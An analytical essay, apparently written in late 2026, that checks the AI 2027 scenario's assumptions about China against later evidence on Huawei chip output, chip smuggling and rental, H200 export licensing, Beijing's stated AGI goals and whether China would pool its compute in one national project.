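A week after AI 2027 appeared, the Chinese company Huawei announced the CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of its Ascend AI chips so tightly that they can work almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, links 72. In an online discussion of the scenario, one reader objected that its compute forecast did not cover Chinese chip production at all. He mostly accepted the conclusion that China would be short of compute, but thought the omission made the forecast look unserious.

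CloudMatrix mattered to that debate because AI 2027's research boom depends on running very large reasoning models at high speed, which takes many chips with fast links between them. Chinese companies had lacked such a system. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *China GenAI*, CloudMatrix has twice the performance of the NVL72 but costs more and uses about four times as much power. Electricity is cheap and plentiful in China, so the extra power use matters less there than it would in the United States.

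One of the scenario's writers replied that the forecast did estimate China's total compute, including domestic production, smuggling and legal purchases. AI Futures Project also wrote in *Why America Wins* that Huawei's CloudMatrix needed about twice the silicon wafer area and twice the memory to match Nvidia's best servers, which might roughly double the manufacturing cost. It also depended on wafers from TSMC and on South Korean memory, so the cost could rise further if Huawei had to use Chinese suppliers.

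Estimates for 2026 mostly support the reply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

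Huawei is limited partly by the factory process. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei's most powerful chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the four-year-old H100.

The tighter limit for now is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before American controls on it took effect in December 2024. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that they bought 13 million stacks, 7 million of which Samsung shipped in the month between the controls' announcement and their start. Epoch AI expects this stockpile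 to run out in 2026. It estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year will use Chinese-made HBM, while half will use slower memory and the rest will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

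Huawei's chips compete better with Nvidia's on price for running models than for training them. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the newest Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At these prices, Nvidia's chip does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, a bigger gap than the twofold one in *Why America Wins*. But the two chips move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar, which often limits the speed of a finished model. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers there to help, but had to go back to Nvidia.

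Chinese companies would buy more AI chips from Huawei if it could make more. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

### Smuggled chips

The scenario lists smuggled chips first among China's sources, and later research confirms that smuggling is large, though its scale is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first method starts with chips known from indictments and press investigations to have left legal supply chains, then adjusts for undiscovered cases. It gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third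 of China's compute, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The most uncertain number in the first method is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, but considers anything from 10% to 80% possible. Two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 280,000 H100-equivalents in its table of alleged diversions.

The Megaspeed case is in dispute. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and that Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in an audit. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the second-largest case in Epoch AI's table mostly disappears. ABC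 News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

Other evidence does not depend on Megaspeed. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the difference as a sign of smuggling. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted chips to China, including through purchases by universities.

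Some of these chips may have reached the companies that make China's best models. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

*Why America Wins* assumes that enforcement of chip export controls will stay mediocre through 2027, and it has been mediocre so far. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. American policymakers are increasingly interested in technology that would let regulators check a chip's location.

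### Rented chips

AI 2027 does not mention rented chips among China's sources in mid-2026, although they are the largest source in ChinaTalk's count. Renting was generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought. Smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute by Grunewald's estimate and slightly more than half by ChinaTalk's count.

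A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to supply such chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far below the tens of thousands of chips in a large training cluster. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

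By ChinaTalk's figures, China could lose more than a third of the compute available to it. It is too early to know how much it will lose, since the 90 days run until February 2027 and the department is accepting comments on the rule until January. But the rule fits the prediction in *Why America Wins* that Washington would tighten its controls as it took the AI race more seriously.

### Licensed chips that China turned away

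American policy on direct sales moved the other way for a year, and China's response was something AI 2027 did not foresee.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI. On 8 December the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. The US government was to collect a 25% tariff on the sales. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale to China, and argues that the controls should have stayed.

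Expecting large orders, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, according to the think tank IFP, and then paused production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. In mid-March Huang announced that Nvidia had the approvals and would resume production. But in July the official in charge of American export controls told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported.

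In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing was reluctant to rely more on American technology.

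Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China less than two weeks later, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s reached the mainland.

The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia had sold all those chips for $2.4 billion, each would have cost $4,000, far less than an H200 is worth. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or the stockpile is smaller than reported. An H200 counts as roughly one H100, so if the figure is right, Beijing was holding back about as much compute as smugglers had brought into China in two years. Letting the chips in would have raised the mainland's compute by about a third.

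The United States still bans sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China, so export controls keep compute scarce there. In AI 2027, China's leadership tries to gather as many chips as it can, but in 2026 the real Chinese government added to the scarcity. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing did so because it would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia, even though Nvidia's chips are better.

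### Why the 2030s would suit China better

A country's share of the world's AI compute can change quickly, because recently sold chips make up most of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that pace, about 60% of all the AI compute ever sold was sold in the past year, and 84% in the past two years. A country that stops getting chips loses most of its share within two or three years, and one that learns to make good chips in large numbers can gain share just as fast.

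For now this works against China. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *Why America Wins* gives a similar split, with a higher share for China. 何 reported that the American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026. Huawei's chip output is not quite doubling in a year when the world market grows about 2.5 times, so domestic production alone cannot hold China's share steady. The scenario's drop in China's share from 12% in mid-2026 to 10% a year later is a reasonable guess, and the new rule on rented chips makes a larger drop possible.

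AI Futures Project expects the balance to shift in the 2030s for two reasons. The first is China's own chip production. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV lithography machines, and copying them will take China many years. If the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, the team thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement that also covered key equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s.

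The second reason is electricity. Until 2027 or 2028, chip supply limits AI companies more than power supply does, and the team expects American companies to find the power they need. If AI keeps growing into the 2030s, power could become the main limit, and China can build power stations much faster than the United States.

The team therefore accepts that China will be in a strong position if AI does not begin to speed up its own development until the 2030s, later than the team expects. For readers who care most about the race with China, the team recommends enforcing the chip controls. Poor enforcement would leave the United States with a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030, while strict enforcement would give it a strong lead until 2035 or later. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls had a budget of only about $200 million, and the team thinks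 a few hundred million dollars more would be enough.

Epoch AI's work on Huawei suggests that China will need longer than that. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. Even if Chinese memory makers expanded faster than analysts expect, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028. Huawei mainly plans to make up for its weak factories by stacking layers of circuits, but its first Ascend chip to use the technique is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. These estimates leave out other Chinese chip designers, and Huawei's software could improve quickly as more Chinese companies use its chips. But the gap is so large that an American lead in compute would probably last into the early 2030s even with mediocre enforcement.

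How sensible it was for Beijing to refuse the H200s also depends on when superintelligence arrives. The refusal left Chinese AI companies with less compute in 2026 and 2027 in return for a stronger domestic chip industry several years later. That was a very bad trade if superintelligence arrives on AI 2027's schedule, but China may be glad to have made it if superintelligence arrives in the late 2030s.

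## What China's leaders want from AI

In AI 2027, China's General Secretary "commits fully" in mid-2026 to a big push on AI that he had long avoided. By December 2026, China's real leaders had made no such commitment publicly. Their main AI policy aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030, and they treat AGI as a subject for research. But several founders of leading Chinese AI companies want to build AGI, and state funds now own part of one, DeepSeek.

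Specialists disagree about what China's leaders want from AI largely because they read the same official documents differently. Spending, orders to companies and decisions about chips are better evidence than the documents' wording, and in 2026 they showed little sign of a race.

### What would count as a race

Nobody in this debate doubts that Beijing wants to lead in AI, but AI 2027's account depends on the more specific claim that China's leaders expect AGI within a few years and think that coming second would be a disaster.

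ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, which dates from early 2025, stages a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic over whether China is racing. It uses the slang term "AGI-pilled" for people who think that AI better than humans at essentially every relevant mental task will probably arrive within years rather than decades, and that this justifies investing on a huge scale. By that definition OpenAI and Anthropic are AGI-pilled. Four kinds of evidence would suggest that a government is too, and that it is racing:

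- It names AGI as a goal and means AI as capable as people.
- It spends as much as the leading American companies do, or gets Chinese companies to.
- It orders companies to work towards AGI.
- It puts being first ahead of its other aims, such as controlling content or becoming independent of foreign suppliers.

Stated goals are the weakest of the four, because they cost nothing.

AI 2027's scenario depends on Xi Jinping, the General Secretary, changing his mind, so a company founder's dream of AGI is not evidence for it. Xi and the Politburo set the direction, and ministries and provinces turn it into funds, rules and competitions. Local officials win promotion by delivering visible results in whatever field the leadership favours, so they have a reason to use the leadership's vocabulary freely. Founders have their own beliefs and, in some cases, their own money.

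### The General Secretary before his change of mind

AI Futures Project's picture of a leader who prefers manufacturing to software has some truth to it. Within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting between Xi and leading entrepreneurs, but ChinaTalk points out that the most prestigious seats went to hardware makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD.

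But Xi had been paying attention to AI for years. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Xi held a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018, four years before ChatGPT. In January 2026 he called AI "epoch-making", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), though he ranked it alongside quantum computing and biotechnology. China's leaders therefore already took AI seriously before 2026, and to match the scenario they would have had to change their minds about what it is for.

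### The AI+ plan

Premier Li Qiang introduced the slogan "AI+" in March 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, turned it into a detailed plan covering six areas, including science, industry, consumption and public administration. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* notes that the plan mentions neither America nor competition. The plan aims for 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035.

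According to Meta-Guide, the percentages measure adoption of smart devices and AI agents, not the share of work that AI does. China could therefore reach 90% with phones and office software that change little about how people work.

China's leaders have domestic reasons to want AI spread through the economy. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* lists a property crisis, an ageing population and falling consumer confidence, all of which higher productivity might ease. The leaders also have a precedent in Internet+, a similar campaign that spread mobile payments and other online services in the mid-2010s. Singer (2025) writes in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, for the Carnegie Endowment, that in such campaigns the central government signals what it wants, local governments and private investors pay for many attempts, and the economy grows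 even though most of the attempts fail.

Singer predicts that AI+ will fall short of its targets. Mobile payments already worked when investors paid to spread them, whereas a hospital needs months or years of development before it can rely on an AI system. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025, to $4.7 billion in the second quarter, the lowest in a decade. Investors have since returned to the best-known companies, and DeepSeek alone raised about $7 billion in its first outside funding round in 2026. But that money pays for better models, and AI+ also needs investors willing to wait for returns on AI in hospitals and factories.

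Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products such as cars, phones and robots. It names Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who talk about AGI as a turning point. This fits what Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, told Congress in April 2026. However, Brookings attributes the pattern partly to export controls, which leave Chinese companies unable to match American spending on compute. Companies that work on efficiency because they can't get chips might behave quite differently if they could, so their behavior under the controls is weak evidence of what they want.

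In late 2026, VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) described officials intent on widespread use of AI that they can monitor and steer. The Business Times' *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* (2026) reported in November that Beijing wants every schoolchild to be AI-literate by 2030. That policy is sensible for a government that expects people to work with AI for decades, but it does nothing to help China reach AGI in 2027.

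### Would spreading AI be the wrong strategy?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that how widely a country uses a technology matters more than who invents it. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies (ones with uses throughout the economy, like electricity) and found that all of them took a long time to spread. Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. Ding was responding to Anthropic's *2028* in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, but his argument also applies to AI 2027 because both expect the US-China contest to be settled in a short period.

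If Ding is right, AI+ has the correct aim, though he doubts that China will carry it out well. He argues that the country has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is worse at spreading technology than at developing it. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of experts' comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China puts cloud computing use at 28% among Chinese organisations and 60% among American ones.

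Ding's argument is weakest on AI that improves itself, the mechanism that drives the scenario. He accepts that self-improvement could make AI different from earlier technologies, but he points to an OpenAI team that built a product without writing any code by hand and, for a while, spent every Friday cleaning up what the AI had produced. One of his readers objected that he still dismisses the possibility too quickly. In AI 2027, a leader's advantage compounds within months, long before factories and hospitals have adopted the technology, and a country that put adoption first would realize its mistake too late.

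So Ding disagrees with the scenario about how AI will develop, but that doesn't show what Beijing wants. If Chinese leaders share his view, they have no reason to race unless they change their minds about the technology, as they do in the scenario.

### The case that AGI is already a state goal

The fullest case against the usual reading is Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. It traces the goal through several levels of government:

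- The 2017 plan included research on "general" AI models with strong powers of generalisation.
- In 2020 the city of Beijing and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and in 2023 the city adopted measures for "exploring new paths" to AGI.
- Anhui and Inner Mongolia held AGI competitions in 2023, and Shanghai began an AGI programme in April 2025.
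- Also in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.
- In June 2025 the industry ministry discussed how to build general large models into manufacturing, and the AI+ plan followed in August.

Much of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The passages the Jamestown Foundation quotes from Xi and the AI+ plan do not use the word AGI. The foundation concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018 but argues that his speech "presupposed" the ambition. The ministry's "general large models" are the ordinary kind behind chatbots. The local programmes do use the word AGI, but loosely. A newsletter article reproduced on Personal Learnings found that the terms AI and AGI "seem almost interchangeable" in such policies, and that the policies offer the usual support for compute, data and applications.

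Only one Chinese national programme labelled AGI has a publicly known size, and it was very small. ChinaTalk describes a funding round in which the industry ministry listed AGI alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects planned data centres with 1,024 chips each, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

The Jamestown Foundation argues more convincingly that spreading AI and advancing the frontier support each other. Adoption earns money and political credit, and breakthroughs make China less dependent on foreign technology. On this view, it is a mistake to treat the two as alternatives, or to take AI+ as evidence that Beijing lacks interest in AGI. That seems right, but Beijing could want both without being in a hurry, and the plan's milestones run to 2035.

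The Wire China argued in 2026 that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 had shown it was a misconception that China is "not AGI-pilled". A year earlier, its article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* had called the story of an AGI race misleading. The two articles are compatible if the first is about companies and the second about the state. Strong models show that Moonshot and Z.ai are working at the frontier, but they aren't evidence of whether Xi cares when AGI arrives.

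### The AGI passage in the Five-Year Plan

The best evidence of the leadership's position is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026 and which guides policy until 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. One sentence encourages innovation in several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, and adds that China should "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence".

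The translation of 通用人工智能 is disputed, because it can mean either AGI or merely "general-purpose AI". Soon after the Politburo first used the term in spring 2023, an article in *People's Daily* explained that it meant AI that can do many tasks, as opposed to specialised AI. A translator's note in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also gives "general-purpose AI" as the better translation, because Chinese writers who use the term usually mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that thinks like a person.

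Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that this reading no longer works. The plan's next sentence promotes "general-purpose large models" as a separate item, so the earlier term must refer to something else. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to DigiChina, still translates it as general-purpose AI. Qian has the better argument, because the drafters had a separate term for today's large models. Her reading shows that AGI is a distinct research goal, but not how powerful an AI the drafters had in mind.

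The plan's sentence on AGI is weak evidence that China is racing to build it. The plan uses "explore" for AGI but "fully implement" for AI+. AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary or in the government's 2026 work report, which sets the tasks for the year, and Costigan infers that officials regard it as a longer-term aim. If the government had decided to race, it would have put AGI among the year's tasks.

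Other wording in the plan is more urgent. Chorzempa quotes military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions" and a promise to win the initiative in "fierce international competition". He compares this language with the Trump administration's AI plan, which seeks unchallenged American dominance. But the Chinese phrases are about technology in general or about AI as an industry, and would also suit a campaign to build better factory robots.

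### How the idea reached the leadership

In AI 2027, hawks in the Party persuade the General Secretary. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and describes scientists trying to persuade the leadership from below, by presenting their AGI research as a way to meet the state's existing aims. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo study session that Xi chaired. Several phrases in the Five-Year Plan closely match ones that leading AI scientists had used in earlier talks about AGI.

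These scientists often have a different kind of AGI in mind. Many American researchers expect AI to write the code and run the experiments that produce better AI. The Chinese scientists Qian follows expect progress to come from contact with the physical world:

1. Developers build a model that handles images, sound and text and can predict how its surroundings will respond to an action.
2. They put it into a robot, which acts in the real world.
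3. The results become training data, the model improves, and the cycle repeats.

CSET reports that Wuhan is already testing a version of this approach, with a nationwide rollout planned. A cycle that runs through robots is much slower than one through software, but it uses China's factories and needs fewer of the chips China lacks. Qian suspects that the chip shortage is part of the theory's appeal.

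If Xi committed to AGI on this advice, the result might look little like AI 2027. He might pay for robot training centres across the provinces instead of a single giant data centre. To act as the scenario describes, he would have to adopt the American view of how AGI will arrive or listen to different advisers.

### What the founders want

Some founders are much closer to the American view. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and Eddie Wu says it is Alibaba's ultimate goal. But Baidu's Robin Li thinks today's AI is far from AGI, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants China to concentrate on practical problems.

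The most detailed account is of Liang Wenfeng, whose company, DeepSeek, is the nearest real equivalent to DeepCent. An apparent transcript of his four-hour meeting with investors in May 2026 leaked that July. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) noted that DeepSeek had not confirmed it was genuine. In the transcript, Liang calls AGI the "main quest" and puts almost everything else second. He considers models of the physical world irrelevant to greater intelligence. He expects AI research to become self-improving first and AI itself to then solve robotics, which is the path AI 2027 describes.

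DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, does not sound as if he is racing. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he expects the United States to stay ahead for now and sees China's role as making AI cheap. He claimed that his researchers rarely work overtime and spend at least half their time on projects of their own choosing. The dangers of AGI never came up. If he expected the winner to gain control of the world within two years, he would presumably run his company differently.

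American visitors to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July heard something similar from other companies. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that Chinese laboratories think of AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and as one long-term goal among several.

A company can still speed up its research without thinking of the work as a race to AGI. Qian points to MiniMax, which Chinese competitors regard as purely commercial, and which claimed in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. It called the system a "self-evolving closed loop", but neither organisation used the term "recursive self-improvement" or its Chinese equivalent. In AI 2027's terms, China's progress multiplier could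 be rising without any decision by the General Secretary.

### Whether Beijing committed in 2026

The state's investment in DeepSeek is the strongest candidate for a change in 2026. Liang had long funded the company through his hedge fund. In May it completed its first outside funding round, worth 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), with Liang contributing 40%, according to The Low Down. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026) reported that the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a central government fund, also took part. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes a much larger round in October that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

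These investments came at about the time AI 2027 predicted a national push. They tie the state to a company that openly wants AGI, but they fall well short of nationalisation. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, concluded that the first round left Liang firmly in control. Liang told investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails, though Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek's valuation depends partly on investors expecting a rescue.

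China spends far less on AI than the United States. The national AI fund began with 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. In January 2025 the Bank of China, a state bank, promised 1 trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year, for robotics, biotechnology and new materials as well as AI models. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026. Most American spending is private, so a fair comparison must include Chinese companies, but Alibaba's record commitment is only $52 billion over three years.

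Beijing has also not publicly ordered companies to pursue AGI. Charles Sun of Yale writes in DigiChina that the state shapes incentives but does not tell companies which models to build. For example, the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University notes that the Five-Year Plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach on state-funded projects, the opposite of what the scenario's General Secretary does. Local rewards also favour applications. Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, pays companies 1 million yuan for releasing a model openly and 5 million yuan for AI products used in manufacturing and heavy industry, according to American Affairs.

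Beijing's handling of chips is the clearest evidence of how urgent China's leaders think AGI is. They reportedly left hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which they would be very unlikely to do if they believed AGI would arrive in 2027, but might well do if they cared mainly about self-reliance.

Xi gave the keynote at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, the first time he had done so in its nine-year history, but he spoke about openness, AI+ and human control. The stated goal is ambiguous, but by every other test, nothing public in 2026 matches the commitment in AI 2027.

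### How a secret commitment would show

The Politburo could decide to race without telling anyone. American Affairs cites new reasons to think that officials take superintelligence seriously, but concludes that the central government has not settled on one approach. China's leaders could also change their minds suddenly. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst whom Qian quotes, warns that the later a country comes to believe in AGI, the harder it is to catch up, and that dangerous outcomes become quite possible. AI 2027 describes such a case, in which China's leadership comes to believe in AGI late and considers theft and war.

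Speeches would be a poor guide to what China's leaders want from AI. Qian argues that Western analysts listen for words such as "recursive self-improvement" that Chinese researchers have no reason to use. ChinaTalk suggests watching whether the government or big investors start to concentrate resources and change their tone at the same time.

Concentrating resources would be hard to hide. In the scenario, more than 80% of new chips go to one site. Alibaba and Tencent publish accounts and sell cloud computing, so their investors and customers would probably notice missing capacity or higher prices. Well-known researchers would stop publishing or leave their companies, and DeepSeek's staff could no longer choose half their own work. No public signs of any of this had appeared by December 2026, although a project a few months old might not have produced them yet.

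Beijing's handling of the H200s in Hong Kong is a simpler test. Refusing them does not quite rule out a secret push, because leaders who feared that American chips contained tracking devices might keep them away from a secure project. But ordinary companies could still have used them, freeing Chinese chips for the project. If Beijing suddenly let in the whole stockpile and sent most of it to one operator, that would be much stronger evidence of a race than the word "AGI" in next year's work report.

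## Whether China would pool its chips in one national project

In AI 2027, China makes up for its chip shortage by pooling most of its chips in a single project, starting in mid-2026. By December 2026, nobody had reported a merger of China's leading AI companies or a national zone for their chips, and new competitors were still entering.

The Chinese state probably has the power to concentrate chips, but in 2026 it showed little interest in doing so, and it would have hurt its companies badly. The AI 2027 team replies that assuming China pools its chips is generous to China. This is true of compute, because if China pooled a third of its compute instead of two thirds, the leading American company would have three to four times as much as the Chinese project, instead of at most twice as much.

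### What the scenario has Beijing do

In AI 2027, the General Secretary brings the companies together gradually. In mid-2026 he makes them share information, and over the next year the best researchers move into a collective that DeepCent leads. According to a footnote, the companies at first share only ideas because they are busy finishing work they have already started. By the end of 2026 they also share model weights and divide up the work, so one data centre might train a new model while another produces training data and a third runs experiments.

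In AI 2027, the collective uses almost half of China's AI compute in mid-2026, including chips outside the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear plant. The CDZ receives more than 80% of new chips, and that share passes 90% by the end of the year. The compute outside the collective mostly runs existing services, such as social networks' recommendation systems, or sits in clusters too small and scattered to be much use. By February 2027, the CDZ has 2 million H100-equivalents, about 40% of China's compute, and draws 2 gigawatts of power.

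The team's documents give different figures for the pooled share, partly because it grows over time. In mid-2026, China pools about 6 of the 12 percentage points of the world's AI compute that it controls. In *Why America Wins*, it pools 10 of 15 points. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on chips, expects 12 of China's 13 points to be working on AGI by the end of 2027. Anyone who finds "almost half" implausible is therefore objecting to the lowest of these estimates.

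### What pooling does to the lag

AI Futures Project argues that a country's total compute matters less than the amount in its largest project. In 2025 it estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China had 10% in one project, the American leader, with 15% to 20%, would have 1.5 to 2 times as much. If China pooled only a third of its 15% share, it would have 5%, and the American leader would have three to four times as much.

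Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year. If the Chinese project's compute grows equally fast, it reaches the leader's current level after 12 × ln(r) / ln(3.4) months, where r is the ratio of the leader's compute to the project's. A ratio of 1.5 to 2 gives four to seven months, close to the three-to-six-month lag AI Futures Project expects for China. A ratio of 3 to 4 gives 11 to 14 months. If DeepSeek used only its own 1%, it would be more than two years behind.

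Chinese companies did not pool their chips in 2026, yet testers put the best of them two to eight months behind, far less than two years. They had other ways to catch up, such as published research, distillation and chips rented abroad. Pooling therefore can't explain why China stayed close, and the months above are best read as a handicap that China would have to overcome by other means. AI Futures Project's argument is mainly about 2027, when it expects AI to do most of the research and a shortage of chips to limit its pace, and nobody can test that yet.

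AI Futures Project's 15 points is also at the high end of the estimates of China's total. This table keeps the American leader at 15 to 20 points and shows how many times more compute it would have than the Chinese project:

| China's share of world compute | Source | Two thirds pooled | One third pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | AI Futures Project, *Why America Wins* | 1.5 to 2 | 3 to 4 |
| 12% | AI Futures Project, mid-2026 in the scenario | 1.9 to 2.5 | 3.8 to 5 |
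| 9% | ChinaTalk, without chips rented abroad | 2.5 to 3.3 | 5 to 6.7 |
| 5% | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | 4.5 to 6 | 9 to 12 |

The bottom row understates China's position because Epoch AI's count is incomplete. By that estimate, even if China pooled every chip its companies owned, the leader would still have three to four times as much computing power.

The American side of the comparison looks reasonable. According to Epoch AI, outside forecasts imply that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have roughly four times as much compute at the end of 2026 as a year earlier. Dean puts growth in the world's total at 2.25 times a year, so the leaders' shares of world compute should be rising.

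### Whether the state could take the chips

Beijing supervises its AI companies closely, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described in an interview for ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Before releasing a model, a company has to submit a battery of tests to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. In 2023, companies held back models for three to six months while the regulator wrote its first rules for generative AI. At one time the regulator also called in the companies' policy staff every week, and at one meeting it asked what they thought of the Hollywood writers' strikes.

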